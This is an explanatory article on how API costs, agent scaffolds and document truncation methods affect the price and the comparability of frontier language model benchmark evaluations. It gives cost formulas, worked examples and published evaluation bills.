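# How cost limits shape the evaluation of frontier language models: shortened inputs, capped runs and the comparability of scores

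## What an evaluation run consists of and how its cost adds up

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and an evaluation tests what it can do. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside testers, such as university groups and government institutes, also run benchmarks. Every run costs money, because the company that operates a model charges for the text that goes in and the text that comes out. For frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, these charges add up quickly, so evaluators shorten documents, stop long attempts early or ask fewer questions. These measures are an ordinary part of test design, but while some only make the result less precise, others change the task the model is given.

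### The parts of a run

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and providers charge per token. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates in its price list, *Pricing*, that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, input and output together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

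Evaluators usually access a frontier model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. In the simplest kind of test, the evaluator's program sends a question, gets an answer and scores it.

Tests of agents take longer. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A program called a scaffold sends the model prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including all its turns and tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

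The result then has to be scored. If a task has a checkable outcome, ordinary code can do this. For example, when an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the code looks for the reservation in the database. For essays, summaries and other open-ended answers, evaluators often use a grading model, a second language model that compares the answer with a reference or a list of criteria. The grading model also costs money. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested models on professional writing tasks such as summarising court cases. They used a cheaper open model to extract the relevant points from each answer. Partly to save money, they also used one judge model instead of several, after checking that a second judge mostly agreed with it.

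An evaluation protocol consists of all the settings of a test other than the model: prompts, scaffold, tools, limits, number of attempts and grading. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names three principles for designing a protocol: cost control, comparability between models and resemblance to real use. These principles can conflict.

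### The cost formula

The bill for a study is roughly

**models × questions × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tool, machine and grading costs**

The token counts here are averages for one attempt. Since prices and token counts differ between models, an exact calculation works out each model's cost separately and adds the results. Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model has to generate them one at a time. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The choice of model alone can therefore change the price per token by a factor of 100.

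The formula includes repeats because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Its token use and cost vary too. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. When asked beforehand to predict their token use, the models systematically underestimated it, and their predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). Evaluators have little besides a small trial run to help them estimate the cost of an agent test in advance.

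The last terms of the formula, tool fees and machine time, are easy to overlook. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches, and tasks that run code need a machine to run it on. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of ten agent applications at public cloud prices. For one of them, an automated research agent that ran scientific simulations on graphics processors, machine time made up more than 99% of the cost of a request. Capping that agent's tokens would save almost nothing unless the cap also ended the simulations sooner.

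An evaluator can cut every factor in the formula, and most cuts reduce the cost proportionally. Halving the questions or the repeats, for example, halves the token bill. But the cuts affect the test differently. Dropping questions or repeats leaves the remaining attempts unchanged, so it mainly widens the margin of error. Cutting the tokens within an attempt changes the attempt itself. A shortened document may no longer contain the answer, and an agent that hits its turn limit may have been one step from finishing. A cheaper grading model doesn't change the answers but may mark them differently.

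### Long documents

For example, a benchmark might ask 500 questions, each about a different document of 200,000 tokens. At an input price of $5 per million tokens, one run sends 100 million tokens and costs $500. Testing ten models five times each takes 50 runs and costs $25,000. If the evaluator cuts every document to 32,000 tokens, a run sends 16 million tokens and costs $80, and the whole study costs $4,000.

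Documents of this size occur in practice. The court cases that Ruan and colleagues used average 113,745 tokens, and the longest inputs in their benchmark exceed 200,000.

The example leaves out the cost of the answers. If each answer has 1,000 tokens and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the answers add $12.50 to a run. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. At 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the output would cost $250 a run, about three times as much as the shortened documents. That makes output the next thing to cut once an evaluator has greatly shortened the input.

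Some providers also charge more per token for long prompts, so truncation cuts the cost by more than it cuts the token count. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the input price rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens. The full-length run would cost $50 on that model and the shortened run $1.60, a ratio of about 31 to 1, compared with about 6 to 1 at a flat price. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the entire request when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens.

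### Agents that reread their own history

With agents, most of the bill comes from repetition. The simplest scaffold sends the whole history again at every turn, because the model needs it to know what has happened so far. Suppose every turn adds *d* tokens. The model then reads *d* tokens at the first turn, 2*d* at the second and *kd* at turn *k*, so that over *T* turns it reads

*d*(1 + 2 + … + *T*) = *dT*(*T* + 1)/2

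With *d* = 2,000, the model reads 2.55 million tokens in an attempt of 50 turns and 10.1 million in one of 100 turns, so doubling the turns means about four times the reading. At $5 per million tokens, the input for one attempt at one task costs $12.75 at 50 turns and $50.50 at 100. The context window does very little to limit the total, because the history at the end of the longer attempt is only 200,000 tokens long and fits comfortably into a window of a million.

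*Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the same derivation and compares the result with a scaffold that keeps the prompt at a fixed size, where the total grows only in proportion to the number of turns. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a scaffold that resends everything has processed about six times as many input tokens after 100 turns as one with a fixed 4,000-token prompt, and about 13 times as many after 200. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth for a single agent making tool calls.

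Real trajectories grow less evenly than the formula implies, since opening a large file adds far more tokens than a short command does, but the general pattern holds. Bai and colleagues tested agents on software tasks, using a scaffold that carried the full history forward. The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as models did in single-question code reasoning or in chats about code, and input accounted for most of the difference.

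### Discounts that leave the token count alone

Providers do not charge full price for all this rereading. Before a model writes anything, it computes intermediate values for every token in the prompt. With prompt caching, the provider stores those values and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text, so a changing timestamp at the top of the prompt prevents reuse. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026), the text must usually be at least 1,024 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model, and the values are stored for between five minutes and 24 hours. When the researchers ran a research agent with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions on four models, caching lowered the API cost by between 41% and 80%.

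Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and, on most of its models, a tenth of the input price to read it back (a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2). For the agent of 100 turns at $5 per million tokens, assuming that no stored text expires between turns, the 200,000 tokens of new material cost $1.25 and the 9.9 million tokens of rereading cost $4.95, for a total of $6.20 instead of $50.50. The model still reads the same text at each turn, 10.1 million tokens in all, and rereading is still the larger part of the bill. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work, even though each of that model's output tokens costs fifty times as much as a cached input token.

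The discount depends on the scaffold only adding to the end of the history. When a scaffold clears an old message, everything after that message counts as fresh again, so trimming the history can cut the token count considerably but the bill by much less. Chang and colleagues found that up to 99% of the input came from the cache in applications that only add to the history, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and 1% or less in a research application that rearranged its context at every turn. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening agents' histories, therefore measures both the total number of tokens and an estimated input bill in which a cached token counts as a tenth of a fresh one.

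Batch processing halves the price at both Anthropic and OpenAI if the evaluator submits a large set of requests together and accepts that the answers will come later. The document study above would cost $12,500 instead of $25,000 for the same five billion tokens. Batch processing works well for benchmarks of separate questions but poorly for agents, because each of an agent's requests depends on the result of the previous one. Anthropic also does not offer the discount for the agent sessions that it hosts itself.

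These discounts affect a limit in dollars but not a limit in tokens. A $10 cap on input stops the example agent after 44 turns without caching, but lets it finish all 100 with caching. A cap of two million tokens stops it at the same turn whatever the provider charges.

### Three reasons for a limit

An evaluator might give every model at most 32,000 tokens of each document because one of the models cannot take more, because the evaluator cannot pay for more, or because the evaluator wants every model to work from the same text. A low score means something different in each case.

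A limit set by a model's own context window is a property of the model, so a user with the same documents would run into it too. On a task with company reports averaging more than 60,000 tokens, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, which has a 32,000-token window, scored 17.5 points below the leader on a 100-point scale. Ruan and colleagues attribute this result to the window. Their explanation is plausible but shaky, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than Qwen with a window that was long enough.

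When budget limits an evaluation, the score depends partly on who runs it, and a richer laboratory might have got a different score from the same model. Researchers sometimes report such limits. Bai and colleagues, for example, said they collected three cost predictions per problem from each model because of budget constraints. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

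Evaluators may set a limit to keep conditions equal, even when they could afford longer runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, which gives human experts and AI agents the same computing time, capped at eight hours per task. Without a common limit, a comparison between the two would be hard to interpret. For comparisons between models, the International Network recommends identical scoring but is more cautious about requiring models to produce their answers under identical conditions, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. Token limits raise the same difficulty. On the same software problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, so a common cap that GPT-5 would rarely reach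 could stop the other two before they finish.

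## How large the bills are and who can pay them

Published bills for testing models range from under five dollars to tens of thousands. The kind of task explains much of this range. Running even a hundred thousand short questions is cheap, while a single task that takes an agent hours can cost hundreds of dollars.

### What the money bought

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) provides the best-documented bills from the time before agents. A Stanford group ran 30 models through one large set of tests, and API fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model. The $85 model, which writes code, received only about 60,000 queries, while most of the others received around 600,000. The cheapest model with a full set of queries cost $168. Most of the spread came from the providers' prices. OpenAI's davinci and ada models each processed about 422 million tokens, but davinci cost $8,440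 and ada cost $169. For open models, which anyone can download, the group used its own computing time, between 540 and 4,200 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) per model. Hugging Face estimates that the whole exercise cost roughly $100,000.

Tests of this kind have stayed affordable. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical version of HELM, estimates that evaluating nine models on 35 benchmarks cost at most $11,739, with the grading models included in the total.

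Even the most expensive model in HELM cost less than two cents per query. An agent's attempt costs about a hundred times as much, judging by the largest public record of agent tests, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Its 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average attempt used about 115,000 tokens, compared with roughly 700 for a HELM query.

The HAL leaderboard covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The researchers wrote a common program that runs attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, logs every call to a model and adds up tokens and dollars. They plot accuracy against cost to show which agents no other agent beats on both. The most expensive model was in this group on only one of the nine benchmarks.

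Costs differ widely between the benchmarks. A run of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while a run of Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out 300 tasks on websites, averaged over $450. The most expensive run that Hugging Face found on HAL was on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. It cost $2,829 before any caching discount, or about $17 for each of the 165 GAIA questions that HAL uses.

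*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is even more expensive to run. Agents must replicate 20 machine learning papers without access to the original code. The agent writes the code, a fresh machine runs it, and a grading model checks the result against a list of requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers. The team, mostly at OpenAI, estimated that one 12-hour attempt at a paper by OpenAI's o1 model costs $400 in API fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading adds $66 per paper, which brings the total to $9,320 (Hugging Face rounds it to about $9,500). The team had already reduced the grading cost by using o3-mini instead of o1, which would have cost $830 per paper and agreed with human graders only marginally better.

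To make the test accessible to more groups, the team also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which needs no GPU because it skips running the code and grades only whether the code looks right. The researchers expected attempts to take half as long and cost $4,000 in API fees, and grading to cost $10 per paper, for a total of about $4,200 per evaluation. But the cheaper version measures something different. In o1's attempts, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

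Bills from late 2026 show that agent tests can be cheap. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in simulated business software, and a full run cost between $4.77 and $191, ignoring cache discounts and excluding the simulator and the grading model. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the most tasks, 464, for $16.12. Claude Opus 5 passed 459 for $191, and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 448 for $4.77. A group with $200 could test several good models on this benchmark if it left out the most expensive ones.

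Broad tests of the newest models remain costly. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that a full run of the index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and half that for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 5.7 percent higher.

### How much depends on the scaffold

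In a pair of HAL runs that has become a standard example, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold completed 40% of the Online Mind2Web tasks for $1,577, and GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 42% for $171. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so the gap is only six tasks and the results are practically equal, but one run cost about nine times as much as the other. The runs differ in both model and scaffold, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. Model and scaffold also interact. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

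Exgentic, a study of general-purpose agents, cost $22,000 and found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks, according to Hugging Face. Hugging Face treats this as evidence about scaffolds, but the difference probably also reflects the models' prices. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) says the study combined five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks.

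Runs of the same model in two scaffolds are better evidence, and HAL's leaderboard page *GAIA Benchmark* lists several. The last row below combines the cost on another HAL page, *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, with a run that Hugging Face reports.

| Model on GAIA | Cheaper scaffold | More expensive scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $131, 56% correct | $415, 37% correct |
| Claude Opus 4 | $273, 30% correct | $1,686, 58% correct |
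| o4-mini, high effort | $59, 55% correct | $185, 56% correct |
| o3, medium effort | $136, 33% correct | $2,828, 28% correct |

The scaffold alone can multiply the bill by three to twenty, and the more expensive run may score much better, worse or the same. *GAIA Benchmark* lists nine models twice, counting each effort setting as a separate model. The more expensive run scored higher in four of these pairs and lower in five. Most of these are single runs, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise, but a gap like Claude Opus 4's is too large to be noise.

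Using a cheaper scaffold can lower a model's score. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds written for a single benchmark with a general one that works on several. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it usually scored lower, including in 11 of 12 runs on a coding benchmark. An outside evaluator who saves money this way may report a lower score than the developer did for the same model.

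### Why prices fall and bills don't

A given level of performance gets cheaper quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, took the token counts of past benchmark runs, multiplied them by the prices of the time (April 2024 to November 2025) and fitted the equation

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*

Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder. The coefficient β₂ shows how the price changes each year among models with equal scores. The main analysis leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

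On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, and on competition mathematics it fell by a factor of 11.7, which is why the decline is usually summarized as five to ten times a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the estimate was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes the possibility that the price did not fall. The trend is therefore well supported for questions with short answers but poorly supported for agent tasks, where the bills are highest.

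Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This estimate is also rough, since only a handful of models held a record on each benchmark. Both trends can hold because the first concerns a fixed score and the second concerns the best score available, which keeps rising. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, so the record costs ten times as much as before.

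The extra computation comes from larger models and longer reasoning. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* describes an early example from Artificial Analysis in 2025. On the same seven benchmarks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 generated 44 million tokens and cost $2,767, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, generated 5.5 million and cost $109. o1 cost 25 times as much for eight times the tokens because its price per token was also higher.

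Both trends were visible within a few months of 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $2.75 per index task for Claude Fable 5, then a few weeks old. GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of it at $1.04 per task, and Kimi K3 within three points at $0.94. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 took the lead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at maximum effort, it cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Its cost rose even though Anthropic had cut the price of reading cached text by 75%, which saved about $1.40 per task.

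An evaluator can avoid part of this cost by choosing a lower effort setting. One step below the maximum, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 instead of 66 and cost $2.72 per task instead of $3.76. At the lowest of its five settings, it wrote an eleventh of the tokens and scored 58. But measuring the model's best performance still means paying for the top setting, and the tests also get harder. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cost of $10.85 per task on a later version of the index.

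### Who has to cut

Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of HAL's Online Mind2Web tests, the clearest case of a result missing because of cost. They estimated that testing it would cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined, so they tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. HAL was a well-funded project at Princeton University, with grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and a smaller group would have had to stop much earlier.

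Hugging Face expects academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists to run out of money before they run into technical problems. It estimates that a publishable comparison on PaperBench, with six models and three runs each, would cost over $150,000. The OpenAI team ran a comparison of that size for its own paper, though its bill may have been lower because some of its models were much cheaper than o1. Hugging Face's prediction seems right for universities. Gundlach and colleagues also describe rising costs as a burden on small academic groups, and observe that private companies such as Artificial Analysis have taken over much of the independent testing and publish only part of their data.

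A public institute with a national budget can afford runs that a university department or a newspaper can't. According to Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps to study how performance grows with computation.

Outsiders can lack time as well as money. HELM stopped adding new evaluations to its leaderboards in June 2026. In HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the volunteers who now maintain it mention a shortage of time but not API fees. HAL has also paused testing new models so that it can work on how reliably agents repeat their results. That work is expensive too, since repeating every HAL run eight times would cost about $320,000.

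### Credits, shared results and waiting

These sums are small for developers of frontier models. Training such a model costs $50 million to $100 million by Hugging Face's figures, and a PaperBench run costs less than 0.02% of that. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier guesses that thorough and timely testing of new reasoning models might cost millions of dollars a year, which a large developer could still easily pay. But a university that wants to check developers' results has no training budget to absorb the cost. Evaluation can also be expensive relative to training when the models are small. The makers of Pythia, a family of small research models, released 2,464 saved versions from different stages of training, and testing all of them could cost more than the training did.

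Some developers also give testers free use of their models. The providers of the commercial models in HELM donated enough credits to cover the API fees, so the Stanford group did not have to pay the $10,926 list price itself. OpenAI gave HAL credits for testing OpenAI's models, but HAL couldn't use them for the test it dropped, which was of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A leaderboard that depends on credits will have gaps wherever a developer chooses not to give any, and developers have little reason to fund tests that could hurt them. Credits don't remove other limits on access. Starace and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in PaperBench but couldn't complete the runs because Anthropic's API limited how fast they could send requests.

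Once someone has paid for an evaluation, sharing the results helps other researchers more than credits do. HAL publishes the full logs of its attempts, so others can study them for free. Many groups still pay to repeat the work. Hugging Face mentions an independent reproduction of HAL that cost $46,000, slightly more than the original. Some of this repetition is worth the money, because outsiders can use a log to check how someone graded an attempt, but not whether a second attempt would have gone the same way. A new model also has no outside results to share until someone pays for the first run.

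Because prices fall, evaluators can save money by waiting. A university that couldn't afford to test Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could test GPT-5.6 Sol, which has nearly the same index score, in July for about a third of the price. That is good enough for many research questions, such as how agents at a certain level of ability fail. Waiting works less well for anyone trying to warn of new abilities. Cottier points out that an ability spreads soon after it first appears because it gets cheap, so only the expensive early test leaves time to prepare. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol also can't confirm or refute what Anthropic reported about Claude Fable 5, because the two are different models.

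## How evaluators shorten documents

When a document is too long, an evaluator can remove part of it, select the passages that seem relevant or skip the question. Each method relies on an assumption about where the answer is. Many benchmarks apply the cut separately for each model, so two models tested under the same rule may receive different texts.

### Cutting the end

The simplest method keeps the beginning of the document up to some limit and deletes the rest. This suits documents whose important material comes early, as it often does in medical records. *Budget-Aware Routing for Long Clinical Text* (2026) compares ways of choosing which text to keep when the input limit is small. Keeping the start did best on tests that reward reusing the document's own words.

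Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, cut from the end. They test 39 models on tasks such as summarising court decisions and ministry publications. They never cut the instructions, and they always keep part of the context window free for the answer, so

**room for the document = context window − reserved output − instructions**

The reserve is 512 tokens for windows below 4,096 tokens, 1,024 for windows from 4,096 up to 32,000, and 2,048 for larger ones. Reasoning models get 8,192 to leave room for their reasoning. With a window of 8,000 tokens and 300 tokens of instructions, a non-reasoning model has 8,000 − 1,024 − 300 = 6,676 tokens left for the document.

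Dalerci and colleagues chose not to feed long documents to the models in pieces and combine the results, because they wanted to test the models and not a method of splitting text. They acknowledge that this penalises models with small context windows. The assumption that the start of a document matters most is also doubtful for some of their material, since a court decision often gives its ruling at the end, which is cut first.

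### Cutting the middle

Middle truncation keeps the start and the end and removes the centre. The best-known version comes from Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, a collection of 21 English and Chinese datasets for testing how models handle long texts. If the input *S* has *L* tokens and the model can take at most *M*, with *L* greater than *M*, the rule is

*S*[1 : *L*] → *S*[1 : ⌊*M*/2⌋] + *S*[*L* − ⌊*M*/2⌋ − 1 : *L*]

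The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the plus sign means joining the two pieces. The formula is clearly meant to give half of the allowance to the start of the input and half to the end, though taken literally it makes the second piece two tokens too long. The stated reason is that these parts may contain crucial information such as the instruction or the question.

One of the models tested on LongBench, a version of Llama 2, could take only about 4,000 tokens. The stories in one of the benchmark's datasets average 18,409 words, or roughly 24,000 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. For a story of that length, LongBench keeps the first 2,000 tokens and the last 2,000 and removes the roughly 20,000 in between.

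This rule preserves the question but may remove the text needed to answer it. For one of their question sets, Bai, Lv and colleagues spread the evidence fairly randomly through the documents so that models couldn't benefit from looking only at the start or the end. If the evidence is spread evenly, cutting half the text removes the evidence for about half the questions. In another task, models must count the different passages in a text, ignoring repeats, and a model that sees only part of the text can at best guess.

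Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea in *∞BENCH* to much longer inputs, which average about 200,000 tokens. They remove the middle and join the two ends because they assume that key information, such as instructions and book titles, is usually at the start or end of the prompt. Inputs for the Chinese novel questions average 2.07 million tokens, so a model with a 128,000-token window receives about 6% of a typical one, split equally between the opening and the ending.

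Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which they believe truncation deleted the answer. The chatbot Kimi-Chat had to look up an entry in a very long list, and it did much worse when the entry was near the middle, which the researchers attribute to truncation. By their count, these inputs averaged 121,100 tokens, and Kimi-Chat was supposed to handle 200,000, so they should not have needed cutting. Perhaps the two figures measured length in different units.

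LongBench and MÖVE both keep the instructions, but LongBench treats the whole prompt as one sequence and relies on the instructions being near its start or end, while MÖVE sets them aside before cutting anything. Once the instructions are set aside, the stated reason for cutting the middle no longer applies, and the choice between cutting the middle and cutting the end should depend on where the documents tend to have their important content. LongBench's formula also reserves no room for the answer, which matters little for its mostly short answers but would matter a lot for a reasoning model.

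A third variant keeps text from throughout the document. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of labelled web pages, the researchers reduced every document of more than 30,000 characters to its beginning, a random sample of its middle and its end. These excerpts are enough to tell what a page is about, which was the labelling model's task. If a question concerns one particular sentence, success depends partly on whether the excerpts happen to include it.

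### Dropping worked examples

Many prompts place worked examples, which are sample questions with their answers, before the real question. LongBench's question classification task uses between 100 and 600 of them. Removing whole examples seems the safest way to shorten a prompt because it leaves the real question and its document intact, but it assumes that the remaining examples still show the model what to do. The classification task has 50 categories, so a prompt cut to 40 examples could not show them all.

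*HELMET* (2024), another set of long-text tests, adds or removes examples until the prompt reaches the desired length. Where each example would need a long document of its own, it replaces the document with a short placeholder. The examples still show the model what a question and a good answer look like, but use a small fraction of the tokens.

Cutting by position is less careful. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation* clips the beginning of a prompt that is too long. If the prompt contains worked examples, this removes any instructions above them and then the earliest examples, and the cut can fall in the middle of an example. A comment in the code describes this as clipping "from the end", but the line below it keeps the end and discards the start, so someone who relied on the comment to repeat the test could easily cut the wrong side.

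### Keeping only retrieved passages

Retrieval selects text by its content. The evaluator splits the document into chunks, and a program called a retriever scores how well each chunk matches the question. Only the best chunks go into the prompt. Bai, Lv and colleagues tried this with three retrievers, keeping either the best seven chunks of 200 words or the best three of 500, so that the model got about the same amount of text both ways.

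Unlike either kind of positional cut, retrieval can find an answer anywhere in a document. But it relies on the answer being in a few passages that resemble the question. One ∞BENCH question is how much money a character spends on lunch over a whole novel. The relevant sentences may be in dozens of places, and some may mention a sandwich and a price but not the word "lunch".

Retrieval can also make a test too easy. In another ∞BENCH task, the model must find the one faulty function in a large body of code. The models did so badly that Zhang and colleagues added four answer options, each naming a function. A retriever can now fetch just those four functions, so the model no longer has to handle the rest of the code. The researchers therefore ask users not to use retrieval on this task.

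Some evaluators limit the retrieved text so that different systems get equal amounts. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) compares six systems that store information and look it up later, and in one comparison allows each at most 5,000 tokens of evidence per question. The limit keeps whole entries from the top of the list of retrieved entries, and shortens an entry only if the first one alone is too long. The simplest system never reached the limit, while MemMachine fell from an average of 26,297 tokens to 4,479 and lost some evidence on 2,030 of 2,071 questions.

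A model's provider may also shorten the documents. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic setting that splits documents into chunks, ranks the chunks by relevance and drops the least relevant until the text fits. An evaluator who turns on this setting is testing Cohere's ranking together with the model.

Sometimes even the provider's documentation is unclear about how much of a document a model processes. Cohere sells a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. According to one page of its documentation, the service splits long documents into chunks and processes all of them, while another page gives a default cut at 4,096 tokens. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested this with four copies of a German document of about 7,000 tokens. The answer to the query appeared early in the first copy, past the 5,000-token mark in the second, past 6,000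 tokens in the third, and not at all in the fourth. The test showed that the service ignored everything past the cut, even when the researchers explicitly requested 8,192 tokens.

### Leaving out long documents

An evaluator can also drop every question whose document is too long. The remaining documents stay complete, so truncation doesn't remove information a model needs to answer. But dropping the long documents removes the hardest part of the test, and the score then measures performance on shorter documents only.

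*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) took this route with the data that other programs return to models. About 20% of the collected responses would not fit in a window of 65,000 tokens, and about 5% would not fit in 128,000. The researchers removed the overlong responses and excluded models with windows below 65,000 tokens, so every model could read every remaining response in full. The models can therefore be compared on the same responses, but someone who uses them with company filings, where the longest response ran to almost five million characters, learns little about how they handle long responses.

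### How one rule produces different texts

When evaluators cut a document to fit each model, the amount of text that remains varies, most obviously because context windows differ. In MÖVE, windows range from 2,000 to 256,000 tokens. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test on unusual medical cases, includes models with windows from 8,000 to a million tokens.

Two models with equal windows can still fit different amounts of text because their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ. *Lost in Context* (2026) tested models on a puzzle in which they write out one move after another. A single move takes about 25 tokens with the tokenizers of Anthropic's Claude models and about 13 with those of the other models tested. The ratio comes from one short, repetitive sentence and may not hold for ordinary prose. But *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation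 Models* (2026) also reports that the same questions took different numbers of input tokens on different models. For *AcademicEval* (2025), the researchers downloaded each model's own tokenizer to work out where to cut. That avoids accidental overflow, but the cut can fall at a different word for each model.

MÖVE also reserves more output for reasoning models, so a reasoning model with a window of 128,000 tokens has 6,144 fewer tokens for the document than an ordinary model with the same window. Without such a reserve, the model may run out of space. *LEAPS* (2026) allows reasoning models 16,384 extra tokens of output and warns that, with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the total often exceeds the window and scores fall to nearly zero.

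The tokens reserved for output may also explain why advertised windows can mislead. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, whose official limit is 400,000 tokens. Inputs of about 300,000 tokens consistently failed, as did some of about 250,000, so the researchers settled on 220,000. If OpenAI reserves 128,000 tokens for output, as it does for GPT-6 Astra, only 272,000 remain for input, which would fit these failures fairly well.

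These differences combine when, for example, two hypothetical models are given a report of 480,000 characters. Both have a context window of 128,000 tokens, and MÖVE's rule applies to both. Model A is an ordinary model whose tokenizer averages four characters per token, and Model B is a reasoning model whose tokenizer averages three.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | 128,000 | 128,000 |
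| Reserved for output | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Instructions | 500 | 500 |
| Room for the document | 125,452 | 119,308 |
| Length of the report in tokens | 120,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of the report that fits | 100% | 75% |

Model A receives the whole report, while model B loses the last 122,000 characters. Most of that loss comes from the difference between their tokenizers. With model A's tokenizer, model B would lose fewer than 3,000 characters.

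If the evaluator cuts the middle instead, model B loses the text between 37% and 63% of the way through. It then receives a fact at the 80% mark but not one at the halfway point, the reverse of what happens when the end is cut. Model A can answer questions about both facts under either rule. Someone who sees only the two scores might conclude that model A is better at reading long reports.

Evaluators can avoid this by cutting the text once, before it reaches any model. HELMET measures length with the Llama 2 tokenizer for every model. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of how models judge an unfolding conflict from news articles, sets one limit of 480,000 characters, or about 120,000 tokens. The researchers chose a shared limit so that differences in the answers would not come from differences in information. It fitted all the models' windows, which ranged from 256,000 tokens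 to about a million. However, a shared limit cannot exceed the smallest window, and it removes text that models with larger windows could have read. The study's first prompt contained 158 articles in about 244,000 characters, and the last drew on 1,787 articles. If those were of similar length, most of their text did not fit.

### Cuts that the window forces and cuts that save money

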